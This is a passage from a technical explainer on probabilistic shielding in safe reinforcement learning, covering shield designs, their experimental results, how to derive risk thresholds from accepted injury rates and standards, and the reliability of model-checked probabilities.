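| risky, but unharmed | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.045 + 0.45 × 0.09 = 0.0855 | yes |

The shield allows the second risk in both cases, because in each case it calculates the risk as if the robot would have been careful in the other. The robot's actual risk is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.19 = 0.2305, which exceeds the threshold of 0.2. The optimistic shield is permissive, but it guarantees only that the choices along any single run could have come from some policy that meets the threshold.

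The pessimistic shield instead assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible everywhere else. It adds up incurred safety, the amount by which the agent's choices have reduced the risk compared with the most dangerous policy. In the corner model, that policy has a risk of 0.271, so the robot must first accumulate 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071 of incurred safety. With the coin toss, the worst-case risk falls to 0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.2305. This is a reduction of only 0.0405, so the shield makes the robot be careful instead. Being careful reduces the risk by 0.271 − 0.19 = 0.081, which is enough for the shield to allow anything at the second corner.

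The pessimistic shield always keeps the agent within the threshold, but it can block far more than necessary. In the lift model, it blocks speeding on both floors because, on each floor, it assumes that the robot would have sped on the other. The robot's risk is then 0, although the threshold permits 0.5.

### Saturated shields

In the lift model, a better shield could let the robot speed on the first floor but never on the second. Heck and colleagues call this shield saturated because it is safe and cannot allow anything more without exceeding the threshold. Another saturated shield allows speeding only on the second floor. A third allows it with probability up to 0.3 on the first floor and up to 0.7 on the second, for a total risk of at most 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5.

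Each of these shields allows some policies that the others block, so none of them is the most permissive. The designer, or the method that builds the shield, has to choose where the agent may take its allowed risk. Heck and colleagues prove that every model has at least one saturated shield, but for models with loops their proof does not show how to compute one.

An algorithm therefore builds shields step by step from examples of the agent's behaviour. The first shield allows only the safest actions. The algorithm then takes a history and the agent's next proposed choice from a log, and tentatively adds that choice to what the shield allows. It computes the highest risk of any policy the expanded shield would allow, keeps the choice if that risk is within the threshold, and discards it otherwise. Every intermediate shield is safe, and with more examples the shields approach a saturated one.

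The order of the log matters because pointless risks early on can use up the threshold and leave no room for useful ones. If the first example is speeding on the first floor, it uses up the whole threshold, and the algorithm must reject speeding on the second floor.

The same method works without a log. The agent starts with the strictest shield, and after each episode the algorithm tries to add the choices the agent just proposed to those the shield allows. The shield blocks a new risky choice the first time and may allow it from the next episode on.

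Updating the shield immediately would break the guarantee, even though it would let the agent take a permissible risk at the first attempt. In the lift model, suppose the robot arrives on the first floor and proposes to speed. The algorithm would allow it because the risk fits within the threshold. If the lift had gone to the second floor, the algorithm would have allowed speeding there for the same reason. A robot that speeds on whichever floor it reaches would therefore always be allowed to speed, and would always collide. If the shield stays fixed during an episode, it can allow speeding on only one of the floors.

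### How the shields compare

Heck and colleagues tested the shields in four models: a small corridor with a pit, two grids in which a drone makes deliveries, and a power-management problem in which a device serves requests until its battery runs out. They used a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid one that had learned to prefer safe choices, and one that chose at random. The table gives their results for the greedy agent with a threshold of 0.2. Each cell contains the probability of reaching an unsafe state, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

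| Shield | Power management | Small drone grid | Large drone grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.479 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| Safest actions only | 0; 77% | 0; 21% | 0; 16% |
| Pessimistic | 0; 77% | 0; 21% | 0; 16% |
| Additive δ-shield | 0.479; 100% | 0.240; 100% | 0.139; 92% |
| Optimistic | 0.165; 100% | 0.242; 100% | 0.586; 97% |
| Built from a log | 0.097; 91% | 0.200; 66% | 0.200; 74% |
| Built during use | 0.062; 87% | 0.160; 54% | 0.197; 73% |
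| Built from a log, ignores history | 0.155; 92% | 0.054; 24% | 0; 16% |

The additive δ-shield limits how far an action's risk may exceed the lowest risk available. This rule doesn't guarantee that the agent meets the threshold. In the first two models the shield had no effect, and the agent's risk stayed above the threshold. On the large grid it did better than any of the safe shields, since it met the threshold and allowed 92% of choices. The original δ-shield, which compares risks as a ratio, blocked every risk in all the tests because each model had a policy with no risk.

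On the two drone grids, the shield built from a log used the whole permitted risk of 0.2 and allowed three to five times as many choices as the strictest shield. Ignoring history was a large disadvantage there, but it helped in power management because an approval for one history applied to every other history that led to the same state.

With a threshold of 0.01, the benefit of the shield built from a log depended on the agent. On the small grid, it allowed 22% of the greedy agent's choices, compared with 21% for the strictest shield. It allowed 83% of the timid agent's choices, compared with 55% for the strictest shield.

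The figures for the optimistic shield and the shield built during use come from simulated 50-step episodes, which can miss later failures. This probably explains why the optimistic shield's risk in power management is only 0.165. It allowed every choice, so its risk over an unlimited run should have been close to the unshielded agent's 0.479. The guarantee for the shield built during use doesn't depend on these simulations.

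The shields that learn from examples need more computing power, but not a prohibitive amount. On one processor core, the strictest shield handled between 2,200 and 2,900 decisions per second, counting simulation time. The shield built during use handled between 700 and 1,800. It needed up to 432 megabytes of extra memory, compared with about 10 or less for the strictest shield. It also slows down as episodes get longer, from 2,200 decisions per second with 10-step episodes on the small drone grid to 300 with 200-step episodes.

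The researchers built the logged shields from a million steps of the agent's behaviour. In most cases, the share of allowed choices was close to its final value after 40,000 steps, but not for the greedy agent on the small drone grid. All the methods assume that the designer knows the model's probabilities.

### Carrying the remaining risk in the state

Another solution is to make the agent itself decide where to spend its risk. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues add a number q to the state, which is the risk the agent may still take. The run starts with q equal to the run-level threshold. At every step, the agent proposes probabilities for its actions and also an allowance q(s′) for each state s′ that might come next. The shield requires

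Σₐ π(a) Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) · q(s′) ≤ q

where π(a) is the probability of choosing action a. On average, then, the next allowance can't exceed the current one. Each q(s′) must also be at least the minimal risk of s′, because no policy could keep to a smaller allowance. For an unsafe state, this means an allowance of 1.

The robot starts at the first corner with a risk allowance of q = 0.2 and assigns an allowance q₁ to the second corner. The more risk it takes at the first corner, the less it can allow at the second.

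| Choice at the first corner | Condition | Highest q₁ | Highest probability of being risky at the second corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| careful | q₁ ≤ 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| fair coin | 0.05 + 0.95q₁ ≤ 0.2 | 0.158 | 0.64 |
| risky | 0.1 + 0.9q₁ ≤ 0.2 | 0.111 | 0.12 |

In the last row, for example, the robot hits someone with probability 0.1, which uses an allowance of 1, and reaches the second corner with probability 0.9. The lobby needs an allowance of 0.1, so the robot can take the risk at the second corner with probability x only if 0.1 + 0.09x ≤ 0.111, which gives x ≤ 0.12. The total risk is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111 = 0.2, exactly the threshold. A robot that tosses a coin at the first corner can no longer always take the risk at the second, which the optimistic shield allowed.

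The safety proof works by induction on the number of steps. Unsafe states have an allowance of 1, so an allowance is never less than the probability of being in an unsafe state now. Suppose the allowance of each possible next state is at least the risk from that state over n steps. Then the average of these allowances is at least the risk from the current state over n + 1 steps, and the inequality keeps this average at or below q. So q is at least the risk over any number of steps, including the whole run.

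The shield needs minimal risks that are exact or slightly too high. Ordinary value iteration approaches them from below, so if it stops early, the shield might accept an allowance that no policy can stay within. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use interval iteration, a variant that also computes upper bounds. With exact minimal risks, the best policy under the shield earns as much reward as the best policy that meets the threshold. With upper bounds, its reward comes arbitrarily close to that level as the bounds tighten, provided some policy has a risk strictly below the threshold.

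### Why the two results are compatible

This shield is safe, and by choosing suitable allowances, an agent can follow any policy that meets the threshold. The impossibility proof doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to shields without the information that the agent supplies here.

In the lift model, the robot must divide its allowance of 0.5 between the two floors before the lift moves, choosing allowances q₁ and q₂ that satisfy 0.5q₁ + 0.5q₂ ≤ 0.5. To speed on the first floor, it sets q₁ = 1 and q₂ = 0, and to speed on the second, it does the reverse. When the lift stops at the first floor, the shield can tell from the robot's allowance which choice it made. Speeding on both floors would need q₁ = q₂ = 1, which the inequality rules out.

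The shields of Heck and colleagues take only the agent's choices of action as input, so a designer can attach them to an existing agent. An agent that uses allowances, however, has to learn to assign them. This makes the learning problem larger, because the state includes a continuous number and each decision includes an allowance for every possible next state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues acknowledge that this can slow training.

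### Results with risk allowances

They trained agents with the algorithm PPO under this shield in the following environments.

| Environment | Danger | Permitted risk | States in the safety model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming, the buffer task described earlier | too many fast transmissions | 0.001 | 462 |
| Colour bomb, 9 × 9 grid | bombs | 0.05 | 81 |
| Colour bomb, 15 × 15 grid | bombs | 0.05 | 900 |
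| Bridge crossing, two versions of a 20 × 20 grid | lava | 0.01 | 400 |
| Pacman, 15 × 19 grid | one ghost | 0.01 | over 100,000 |

The shielded agents stayed within the permitted risk throughout training. In the colour-bomb and bridge environments, they reached or came close to the maximum reward of 1. In most environments, they learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO. The difference was larger in the bridge environments, where the unshielded agent immediately learned to go straight towards the goal, while the shielded agent had to find a safer route, over the bridge in one version and around the lava in the other.

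The study also compares the shield with two methods that try to learn the limit during training. PPO-Lagrangian uses an adjustable penalty, and CPO restricts each policy update. Both appeared to learn to respect the limit, but neither earned a high reward in every environment. The low limits might have put them at a disadvantage, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a permitted risk of 0.5. CPO then found the best policy in the smaller colour-bomb environment and in media streaming while staying roughly within the limit, but it did so much more slowly than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian did not converge in either environment. Neither method converged within a million steps in the bridge environments or the larger colour-bomb environment.

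The comparison favours the shield in one respect, because only the shield receives the transition probabilities that matter for safety, while the other methods have to learn from their own violations. The results give a designer with a reliable model good reason to use it for shielding, but they don't show which method would do best without such a model.

### Fixed shares for each step

Goodall and Belardinelli divide the risk budget among the steps in advance, so the agent doesn't have to assign allowances. In a run with T steps, each step's share can be ε/T, where ε is the limit for the whole run. Their shield has a backup policy trained only for safety. The shield lets the agent act if the proposed action, followed by the backup policy, has a risk below the current step's share. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

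To see why the shares limit the total risk, suppose the backup policy has no risk of collision from the starting state. Every collision then comes after some last action by the agent. If that action was at step t, the backup policy has acted ever since, so the probability of such a collision is at most the share for step t. The shares add up to at most ε, so the total probability of a collision is also at most ε.

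The drawback is that an unused share is lost. In the corner model, a limit of 0.2 over three steps gives each step a share of 0.067. Every action at the first corner has a risk of at least 0.1 because of the lobby, so the backup policy takes over there, and again at the second corner and in the lobby. The robot therefore never takes a risk, although the threshold would allow one.

### When the probabilities are unknown

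*Probabilistic Shielding* assumes the designer knows the transition probabilities, at least for the part of the environment that affects safety. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces each unknown probability with a range estimated from data and requires the inequality to hold for the worst values in these ranges. Suppose the designer knows only that the risky action at the first corner causes a collision with probability between 0.08 and 0.12. If the robot is certain to take this action, the worst case requires 0.12 + 0.88q₁ ≤ 0.2, so q₁ can be at most 0.091. The second corner requires q₁ to be at least 0.1, so the shield blocks the choice. More data might narrow the range to between 0.09 and 0.11. The condition then becomes 0.11 + 0.89q₁ ≤ 0.2, which allows q₁ = 0.101, so the robot may take the risky action. In the paper's experiments, agents under such shields also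 earned more reward as the data grew, while agents under a shield that used a single estimate for each probability could exceed the risk limit.

A shield can also work without a model. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) keeps the risk budget in the state but uses a learned estimate of future costs to determine what the agent may do. It limits the expected cost, and its bound during training depends on how accurate the estimate is. The bound is therefore likely to be weakest early in training, when the estimate is based on little experience.

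## How should the threshold be chosen?

The shields and training methods described so far use a threshold that has already been chosen. A designer can choose it by starting with the harm that people are prepared to accept and working out the number in the formula from that.

Suppose the parcel robots in an office building make 20,000 round trips a year. On each trip, a robot crosses a lobby, drives round some blind bends and uses a lift. It can be careful or fast in each place. A state is unsafe if the robot has hit someone.

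| Place | Risk if careful | Risk if fast | Time saved by driving fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby | 0.00004 | 0.00020 | 90 seconds |
| Blind bends | 0.00001 | 0.00010 | 30 seconds |
| Lift | 0.00001 | 0.00006 | 10 seconds |

### The lowest limit that any policy can meet

The designer should compute the minimal risk before choosing a threshold, because no policy can meet a threshold below it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that their training problem has no solution when the threshold is that low.

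Here Pmin=?[F unsafe] returns 0, because a robot that stays at the depot hits nobody. The designer needs the lowest risk for a robot that completes a delivery and returns. If the label "home" means "back at the depot after a delivery", this risk is 1 − Pmax=?[¬unsafe U home]. It is about 0.00006, achieved by a robot that is careful everywhere. A robot that is fast everywhere has a risk of about 0.00036, so a limit above that forbids nothing.

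If the lowest risk is still unacceptable, the designers have to change the task, for example by choosing another route, quieter hours or a lighter robot.

The lowest risk the robot can achieve also depends on how the modeller treats other players. At the junction where the robot has no room to wait, it can meet a limit of 0.04 if the modeller assumes the driver is cooperative or random, but not if the driver is an opponent. Accident statistics reflect how people usually behave, so a limit derived from them is hard to compare with a risk computed for the worst possible driver.

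### From injuries per year to a limit per trip

Suppose the building's owner accepts at most one serious injury in ten years, or 0.1 a year, and one collision in 50 causes a serious injury. The limit R for each trip is then

R = accepted serious injuries per year / (serious injuries per collision × trips per year)

= 0.1 / (0.02 × 20,000) = 0.00025

This limit allows an average of five collisions a year. It depends as much on the estimated severity of collisions as on the number of trips. If one collision in 25 caused a serious injury, the limit would fall to 0.000125.

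The formula and the calculation must cover the same run. The 20,000 runs are round trips, so the model must include the return trip as well as the delivery. If a round trip takes at most ten minutes and the robot makes two decisions a second, the horizon is 1,200 steps and the requirement is P≤0.00025[F≤1200 unsafe]. This is a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per step.

### Dividing the limit among hazards

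The limit of 0.00025 covers every collision, including those whose causes the model leaves out, such as a camera failing to detect someone. If the owner sets aside 0.00003 for those collisions, the formula's threshold becomes 0.00022.

The designer may also want a separate limit for each hazard, for instance because different teams work on the lobby and the lift. The simplest rule is that the limits must add up to no more than the total. The exact probability of at least one harm depends on how the hazards are related. For two hazards with a probability of 0.2 each, it is:

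| Relation between the hazards | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|
| They never occur in the same run | 0.40 |
| They are independent | 0.20 + 0.20 − 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.36 |
| They always occur together | 0.20 |

The sum, 0.40, is never too low, however the hazards are related. The formula for independent hazards, which Jansen and colleagues used to combine the risks from several ghosts, can be too low if the hazards tend to occur in different runs. When the risks are small, the sum is only slightly higher than the exact value for independent hazards. For example, if the robot is fast in the lobby and careful elsewhere, the sum is 0.00022 and the exact value is 0.000219996.

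How the designer divides the total risk allowance matters much more. With equal shares of about 0.000073, the robot could drive fast through the lobby on only 21% of trips, around the bends on 70%, and at the lift on every trip, saving an average of 50 seconds per trip. If the lobby gets most of the allowance, the robot can always drive fast there and save 90 seconds at the same total risk. The designer can avoid dividing the allowance by using a model checker to compute the risk of the whole trip.

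### What a looser limit buys

Before settling on a limit, the designer should vary it and plot the best achievable reward against the risk. For the parcel robots, with time saved as the reward, the curve goes through these points:

| Limit per trip | Best average time saved | How the robot drives |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.00006 | – | no policy completes the trip within the limit |
| 0.00006 | 0 seconds | careful everywhere |
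| 0.00010 | 22.5 seconds | fast through the lobby on a quarter of trips |
| 0.00022 | 90 seconds | always fast through the lobby |
| 0.00031 | 120 seconds | also fast round the bends |
| 0.00036 or more | 130 seconds | fast everywhere |

Raising the limit from 0.00022 to 0.00031 would save another 30 seconds per trip and cause 1.8 more collisions a year on average. The curve can justify a stricter limit than the accepted injury rate requires, but not a looser one, because the owner has already decided how many injuries are acceptable.

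Measured curves can be much less regular. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) trained agents under a shield that learns the transition probabilities during training. The shield allows an action if its risk over the next h steps is at most 0.05. The researchers kept this limit fixed and varied h. In one environment, the agent earns rewards for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well and must not crash into the well. The results are averages over 100 repetitions.

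| Horizon h | Reward | Episodes in which the final policy is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

The same limit of 0.05 led to very different risks. With a horizon of 100 steps, a shield given the true probabilities achieved a reward of 19.86, and 4.5% of episodes were unsafe. Much of the reward lost at that horizon therefore seems to be due to uncertainty in the shield's model rather than to the limit.

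In a second environment, the agent chooses at the start between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. For every tested horizon up to 75 steps, the final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes. With horizons of 100 steps or more, it was always safe, but the reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. A designer could not get a compromise between safety and reward by changing the horizon.

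In a third environment, where an aircraft must avoid another plane, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes at the default horizon of 100 steps. This shield doesn't count risk the agent has already taken. When no action meets the limit, which happened often here, it allows every action whose risk is within 0.01 of the lowest. A designer should therefore plot the risk the trained policy reaches, not the shield's setting.

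Heck and colleagues varied a limit on risk over the whole run. In their small corridor with a pit, the greedy agent's unshielded risk was 0.125. The shield built from a log allowed 2% of the agent's choices at a limit of 0.05, 20% at 0.1 and 97% at 0.2. These percentages don't measure reward, but they show that a shield can become much more permissive over a small range of limits. A designer who tried only 0.05 and 0.2 could easily misjudge how the shield behaves between them.

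### Thresholds in published experiments

Research papers are a poor source for a threshold because most of those in the table give no reason for theirs. For example, *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026), which concerns agents that can't observe the full state, uses a threshold only to illustrate its algorithm.

| Source | What the threshold limits | Value | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | risk of the whole run | 0.001, 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the environment | none |
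| Heck and colleagues, corridor | risk of the whole run | 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 | none |
| Heck and colleagues, other models | risk of the whole run | 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2 | none |
| Brorholt and colleagues | risk of an action over the next 100 steps | 0.05 | none |
| Jansen and colleagues, taxi example | probability of a collision with another car | 0.005 | none, though they call such a limit sensible |
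| Jansen and colleagues, experiments | risk relative to the safest action | not stated | none |
| *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* | risk of the whole run | below 0.3 | illustration |
| El Mqirmi and colleagues | risk of capture for each robot | 0.15, 0.3 and 0.3 | some robots may be more valuable |

El Mqirmi and colleagues explain why the limits might differ between robots, but their reason doesn't explain why the lowest limit is 0.15 rather than 0.05. The two settings in *SC2* allow risks of up to 0.1 and 0.4.

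Such limits are reasonable for testing an algorithm, because nobody gets hurt in simulation and a loose limit makes differences between methods visible after a few thousand runs. But at 20,000 trips a year, even the strictest run-level limit in the table, 0.001, would allow 20 collisions a year, and 0.05 would allow 1,000.

Some methods don't require a threshold. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023), the shield multiplies the probability of each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a robot is equally likely to creep, which is safe with probability 0.99, and to drive fast, which is safe with probability 0.9. The shield changes the probabilities of the two actions to about 0.52 and 0.48, which lowers the risk only from 0.055 to 0.053. A second term in training, weighted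 by a coefficient α, pushes the policy further towards safety. However, the designer can't tell from the value of α how much risk the agent will take, which is the same problem as with a collision penalty.

### How industry and aviation derive their numbers

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as an emergency stop. Engineers assess how much a safety function must reduce risk, then assign it one of four safety integrity levels. For functions that operate continuously or often, each level sets a range for the average frequency of dangerous failures.

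| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

These rates describe failures of the safety function, not injuries. A robot's emergency brake can fail when nobody is nearby, and a robot with perfect brakes can still hit someone who steps out too late for it to stop. A designer therefore can't use a rate from the table directly as p in P≤p[F unsafe].

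For large aircraft, European and American certification guidance on system safety sets a target of at most 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition. The guidance derives this target from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. Aircraft systems caused around a tenth of these accidents, which gives 10⁻⁷ per hour. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, a figure the guidance describes as arbitrary, and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. Aircraft must also be designed so that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

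The parcel-robot calculation also starts with an accepted accident rate, divides it by exposure, and then divides the result among causes. This method transfers to a learned policy, but the numbers transfer less well, for two reasons.

First, engineers can estimate hardware failure rates from records of many similar parts, because parts wear out or break at random. For mistakes in software, IEC 61508 instead prescribes development and testing methods according to the safety integrity level. A learned policy resembles software in this respect. If it misjudges a certain kind of corner, every copy makes the same mistake, and retraining can change its behaviour everywhere at once.

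Second, tests can't confirm rates as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour. If a policy completes n independent trips without a collision, its risk per trip is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Confirming the limit of 0.00022 would therefore take about 13,600 trips without a collision, which is feasible. Confirming a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take three billion hours, or more than 300,000 years of operation.

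### What Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires risk management for high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must test these systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are appropriate to the intended purpose". They must do this before the system goes on the market or into service and, as appropriate, during development. Tests may take place in real-world conditions.

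A requirement such as P≤0.00022[F≤1200 unsafe] could serve as one of these thresholds, but the paragraph of Article 9 that covers them doesn't set a number. The provider has to decide which harms count, whether the limit applies to a trip, an hour or a year, and how confident the test result must be. Another paragraph of Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable both for each hazard and overall, but doesn't specify how to divide the total among hazards.

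The threshold should be "prior defined", meaning that the designer fixes it before the final test. If a provider measures a risk of 0.0004 and only then sets the threshold at 0.0005, passing the test shows nothing. The designer can still compare reward and risk at different thresholds during development.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. According to the National Law Review, it entered into force on 27 July 2026. Leaseurope, a leasing trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems (such as AI used in employment, education and critical infrastructure) and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products (such as medical devices and machinery). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that the same regulation amends the machinery rules, which a robot manufacturer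 should also check.

### Objections to accepting a small risk

A small risk per run can add up to many harms across a fleet. At a risk of 0.0001 per run, a million runs would lead to an expected 100 harmful runs. The designer can account for this by starting from a total for the whole fleet, as in the parcel-robot calculation, but someone must then recalculate the limit when the fleet grows. With 200,000 trips a year instead of 20,000, the limit would fall to 0.000025 per trip, which is below the minimal risk of 0.00006. Even if the robots were always careful, and the owner kept 0.00003 per trip in reserve, they could make only about 55,000 trips a year within the accepted total. Beyond that, the owner would have to make the trips safer or openly accept more injuries.

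The average also doesn't show how the harms cluster. If all the robots run the same software, one faulty update could cause hundreds of collisions in a week after years with hardly any. The expected number of collisions may be the same as if the accidents were independent, but the owner might still find the clustered harm much worse.

A single limit on the probability of collision also doesn't account for how severe the collisions are. The limit of 0.00022 is based on the assumption that one collision in 50 causes a serious injury, and the robot meets it while driving fast through the lobby. If one in 20 collisions at that speed caused a serious injury, the robots would cause about 0.21 serious injuries a year, more than twice what the owner accepted, while still satisfying the formula. The designer can fix this by giving serious injuries their own label and limit. The matching limit is 0.00022/50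 = 0.0000044 per trip, which allows the robot to drive fast through the lobby on only about 35% of trips if it is careful elsewhere.

The formula also doesn't specify who bears the risk. If the robots always drive fast through the lobby, about four of the expected 4.4 collisions a year happen there. If half of those involve the receptionist, that person is hit about twice a year, compared with an average of 0.011 times for the building's 400 employees. Giving collisions with the receptionist their own label would let the designer set a separate limit on them. However, the designer has to think of such groups in advance, and each additional limit makes it more likely that no policy can meet them all.

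The most basic objection to any threshold above zero is that it appears to permit harm. The usual reply is that zero risk is often unattainable. The parcel robots can avoid all risk only by not delivering, and the people with trolleys who would replace them also run into others. If those people had collisions on 0.0003 of their trips, robots with a collision risk of 0.00022 would cause fewer.

This reply shows that some risk may be unavoidable, but the minimal risk here is only 0.00006, so it can't by itself justify 0.00022. The gap matters because an agent that maximises reward will take as much risk as the limit allows if that increases its reward, as the greedy agent of Heck and colleagues did on both drone grids. British safety law is stricter and requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, even if the risks are already low. For the parcel robots, being careful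 in the lobby would prevent 3.2 collisions a year but take 500 extra hours of robot time, or about 156 hours per collision prevented. An owner who chooses 0.00022 has decided that preventing a collision isn't worth that much robot time, and the people who use the lobby may disagree.

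## How far can the computed probability be trusted?

Suppose a model checker computes a probability of 0.99 that the parcel robot never reaches an unsafe state. This is the probability for the model, and it applies to the real robot only if everything in the table is correct.

| What has to be right | Example of an error |
|---|---|
| Labels | nobody labelled a fall down the stairs as unsafe |
| Transition probabilities | the brakes fail more often than the model assumes |
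| Model of other players | drivers yield less often than the model assumes |
| Abstraction | the model leaves out whether the floor is wet |
| Arithmetic | value iteration stopped too early |

More data on the brakes can't correct a missing label, so the designer has to look for each kind of error separately.

### When a transition probability is wrong

In the model with two corners and a lobby, the risky action leads to an unsafe state with probability 0.1. A robot that takes it once has a total risk of 0.19, which meets a limit of 0.2. If the true probability is 0.15, the total risk is 1 − 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.235, and the robot violates the limit despite meeting it in the model.

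| True risk of the risky action | Total risk if taken once | Total risk if taken twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.145 | 0.188 |
| 0.10 | 0.190 | 0.271 |
| 0.15 | 0.235 | 0.350 |

The robot can take the risk once and stay within the limit only if the risk's true probability is at most 1/9, or about 0.111, so the model can underestimate it by no more than 0.011. Overestimating it reduces reward. If the true probability is 0.05, the robot could take the risk at both corners, but a shield that uses the model would prevent it from doing so.

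### Ranges and the data they need

An interval MDP has ranges in place of exact transition probabilities, like the models behind the robust shields described earlier. In each round of value iteration, the model checker assigns the most dangerous next states as much probability as the ranges allow. The risky action could be taken once with a range of 0.09 to 0.11, but not with the wider range of 0.08 to 0.12.

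Hoeffding's inequality tells the designer how many independent tries are enough to estimate a probability to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ:

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, this gives 3.689/0.0002, or about 18,445 tries. The formula holds whatever the true probability is, so the result is often higher than necessary. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, which take the observed frequency into account. If about one try in ten ends in a collision, roughly 3,500 tries give the same precision. But those tries would include about 350 collisions, so the robot can't collect this data among people. The paper's experiments sample every action in every state in a simulator, so the accuracy of the estimates also depends on how closely the simulator matches reality.

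Hoeffding's formula is a poor choice for very small risks. It requires about 184 million trials to estimate a risk to within 0.0001, whereas 13,600 trips without a collision are enough to confirm the limit of 0.00022 from the parcel-robot calculation.

All the ranges in a model have to be right at once. If there are 1,000 of them and the designer wants 95% confidence in the whole model, each range may be wrong with probability at most 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. By Hoeffding's formula, this takes almost three times as much data per range as 95% confidence in a single range.

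Data alone also can't prove that a transition is impossible. A robot that hasn't slipped in 1,000 tries might still slip on the next. *Robust Shielding* therefore assumes either that the designer knows which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has some minimum probability. If that minimum is 0.001, the designer must see an action lead to the same state about 3,700 times, without exception, to rule out any other outcome with 95% confidence.

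When data is scarce, the ranges can be so wide that no policy meets the limit in the worst case. This happened in a slippery version of Pacman, where the researchers could not build a robust shield from the smaller samples. When they could build one, the agents met the limit in the experiments. But each evaluation covered only 15 episodes, which is too few to test small limits, so the evidence for safety at those limits is mainly the proof.

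A cautious shield can also prevent the agent from collecting the data that would make the shield less cautious. In their work on adaptive shields, Brorholt and colleagues give the example of an action with a risk between 10% and 30% and a limit of 20%. A robust shield uses the upper figure, 30%, and blocks the action. The range won't narrow if the agent never takes the action. An optimistic shield uses 10% and allows the action, which produces data but may exceed the limit in the meantime.

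### Confidence is not safety

A result such as "the risk is at most 0.01, with 95% confidence" contains two probabilities. The 0.01 is an upper bound on the chance of harm in a run, provided that the ranges estimated from the data contain the true values. The 95% describes how reliably the method of collecting data produces such ranges, not the share of runs that are safe.

If the ranges are right, on average at most 10 of 1,000 runs end in harm. If misleading data made the ranges wrong, the error affects all 1,000 runs, and the result gives no limit on the harm. Before the data is collected, the probability that a later run will end in harm is at most 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06, where 0.05 is the allowance for wrong ranges. A designer who wants this total to be close to 0.01 needs much more than 95% confidence.

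By Hoeffding's formula, raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.99% takes only about 2.7 times as much data, while halving the error ε takes four times as much.

### When the model leaves something out

Suppose the risky action leads to an unsafe state with probability 0.05 on a dry floor and 0.25 on a wet one, and the floor is wet a quarter of the time. The average probability is 0.1. If the model leaves out the state of the floor, more data will only increase confidence in this average. A robot that takes the risky action once has the computed total risk of 0.19 when averaged over the year, but its total risk during a rainy month is 0.325.

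The ranges don't account for this error because they assume that each action has one fixed distribution over next states. The designer has to check that assumption separately, for instance by comparing the collision rate on wet and dry days.

Pranger and Könighofer use software to generate the model directly from their simulated environment, so the user doesn't have to write or even read it. This avoids errors in translating the simulator into a model, but the model will still contain any inaccuracies in how the simulator represents the real world.

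### Value iteration with an error bound

In the patrol example, where r = 0.01 + 0.9r, value iteration approaches the true risk of 0.1 from below. If the program stops as soon as the value changes by less than 0.001, it returns 0.091 after 23 rounds. The error is 0.009, nine times the tolerance, so the program would wrongly report that the patrol meets a limit of 0.095.

Interval iteration avoids this problem by running a second calculation that starts with 1 for the patrol instead of 0. The same equation then gives upper values of 0.91, 0.829 and so on. The true risk always lies between the values from the two calculations. They differ by less than 0.001 after 66 rounds, so in this example the guarantee takes almost three times as many rounds. If the agent can wait forever in a loop, the upper values may never come down to the true risk unless the program first finds the zero-risk states.

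An analyst can also check a proposed upper bound without repeating the calculation. *Robust Shielding* relies on what it calls an inductive value function, which assigns 1 to every unsafe state and a number to every other state. In each of those other states, some action must have a worst-case average of the next states' numbers that is no higher than the state's own number. Any numbers that pass this test are upper bounds on the minimal risk. For the patrol, 0.101 passes because 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.101 = 0.1009, which is below 0.101, while 0.095 fails because 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.095 = 0.0955, which is above 0.095.

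### Shielding with a learned world model

Goodall and Belardinelli developed approximate model-based shielding for Atari games, which are too large for a model checker. It uses a world model, a set of neural networks that compress what the agent sees into an internal state and predict how that state will change. The agent learns the world model from its own experience, but people supply the safety labels.

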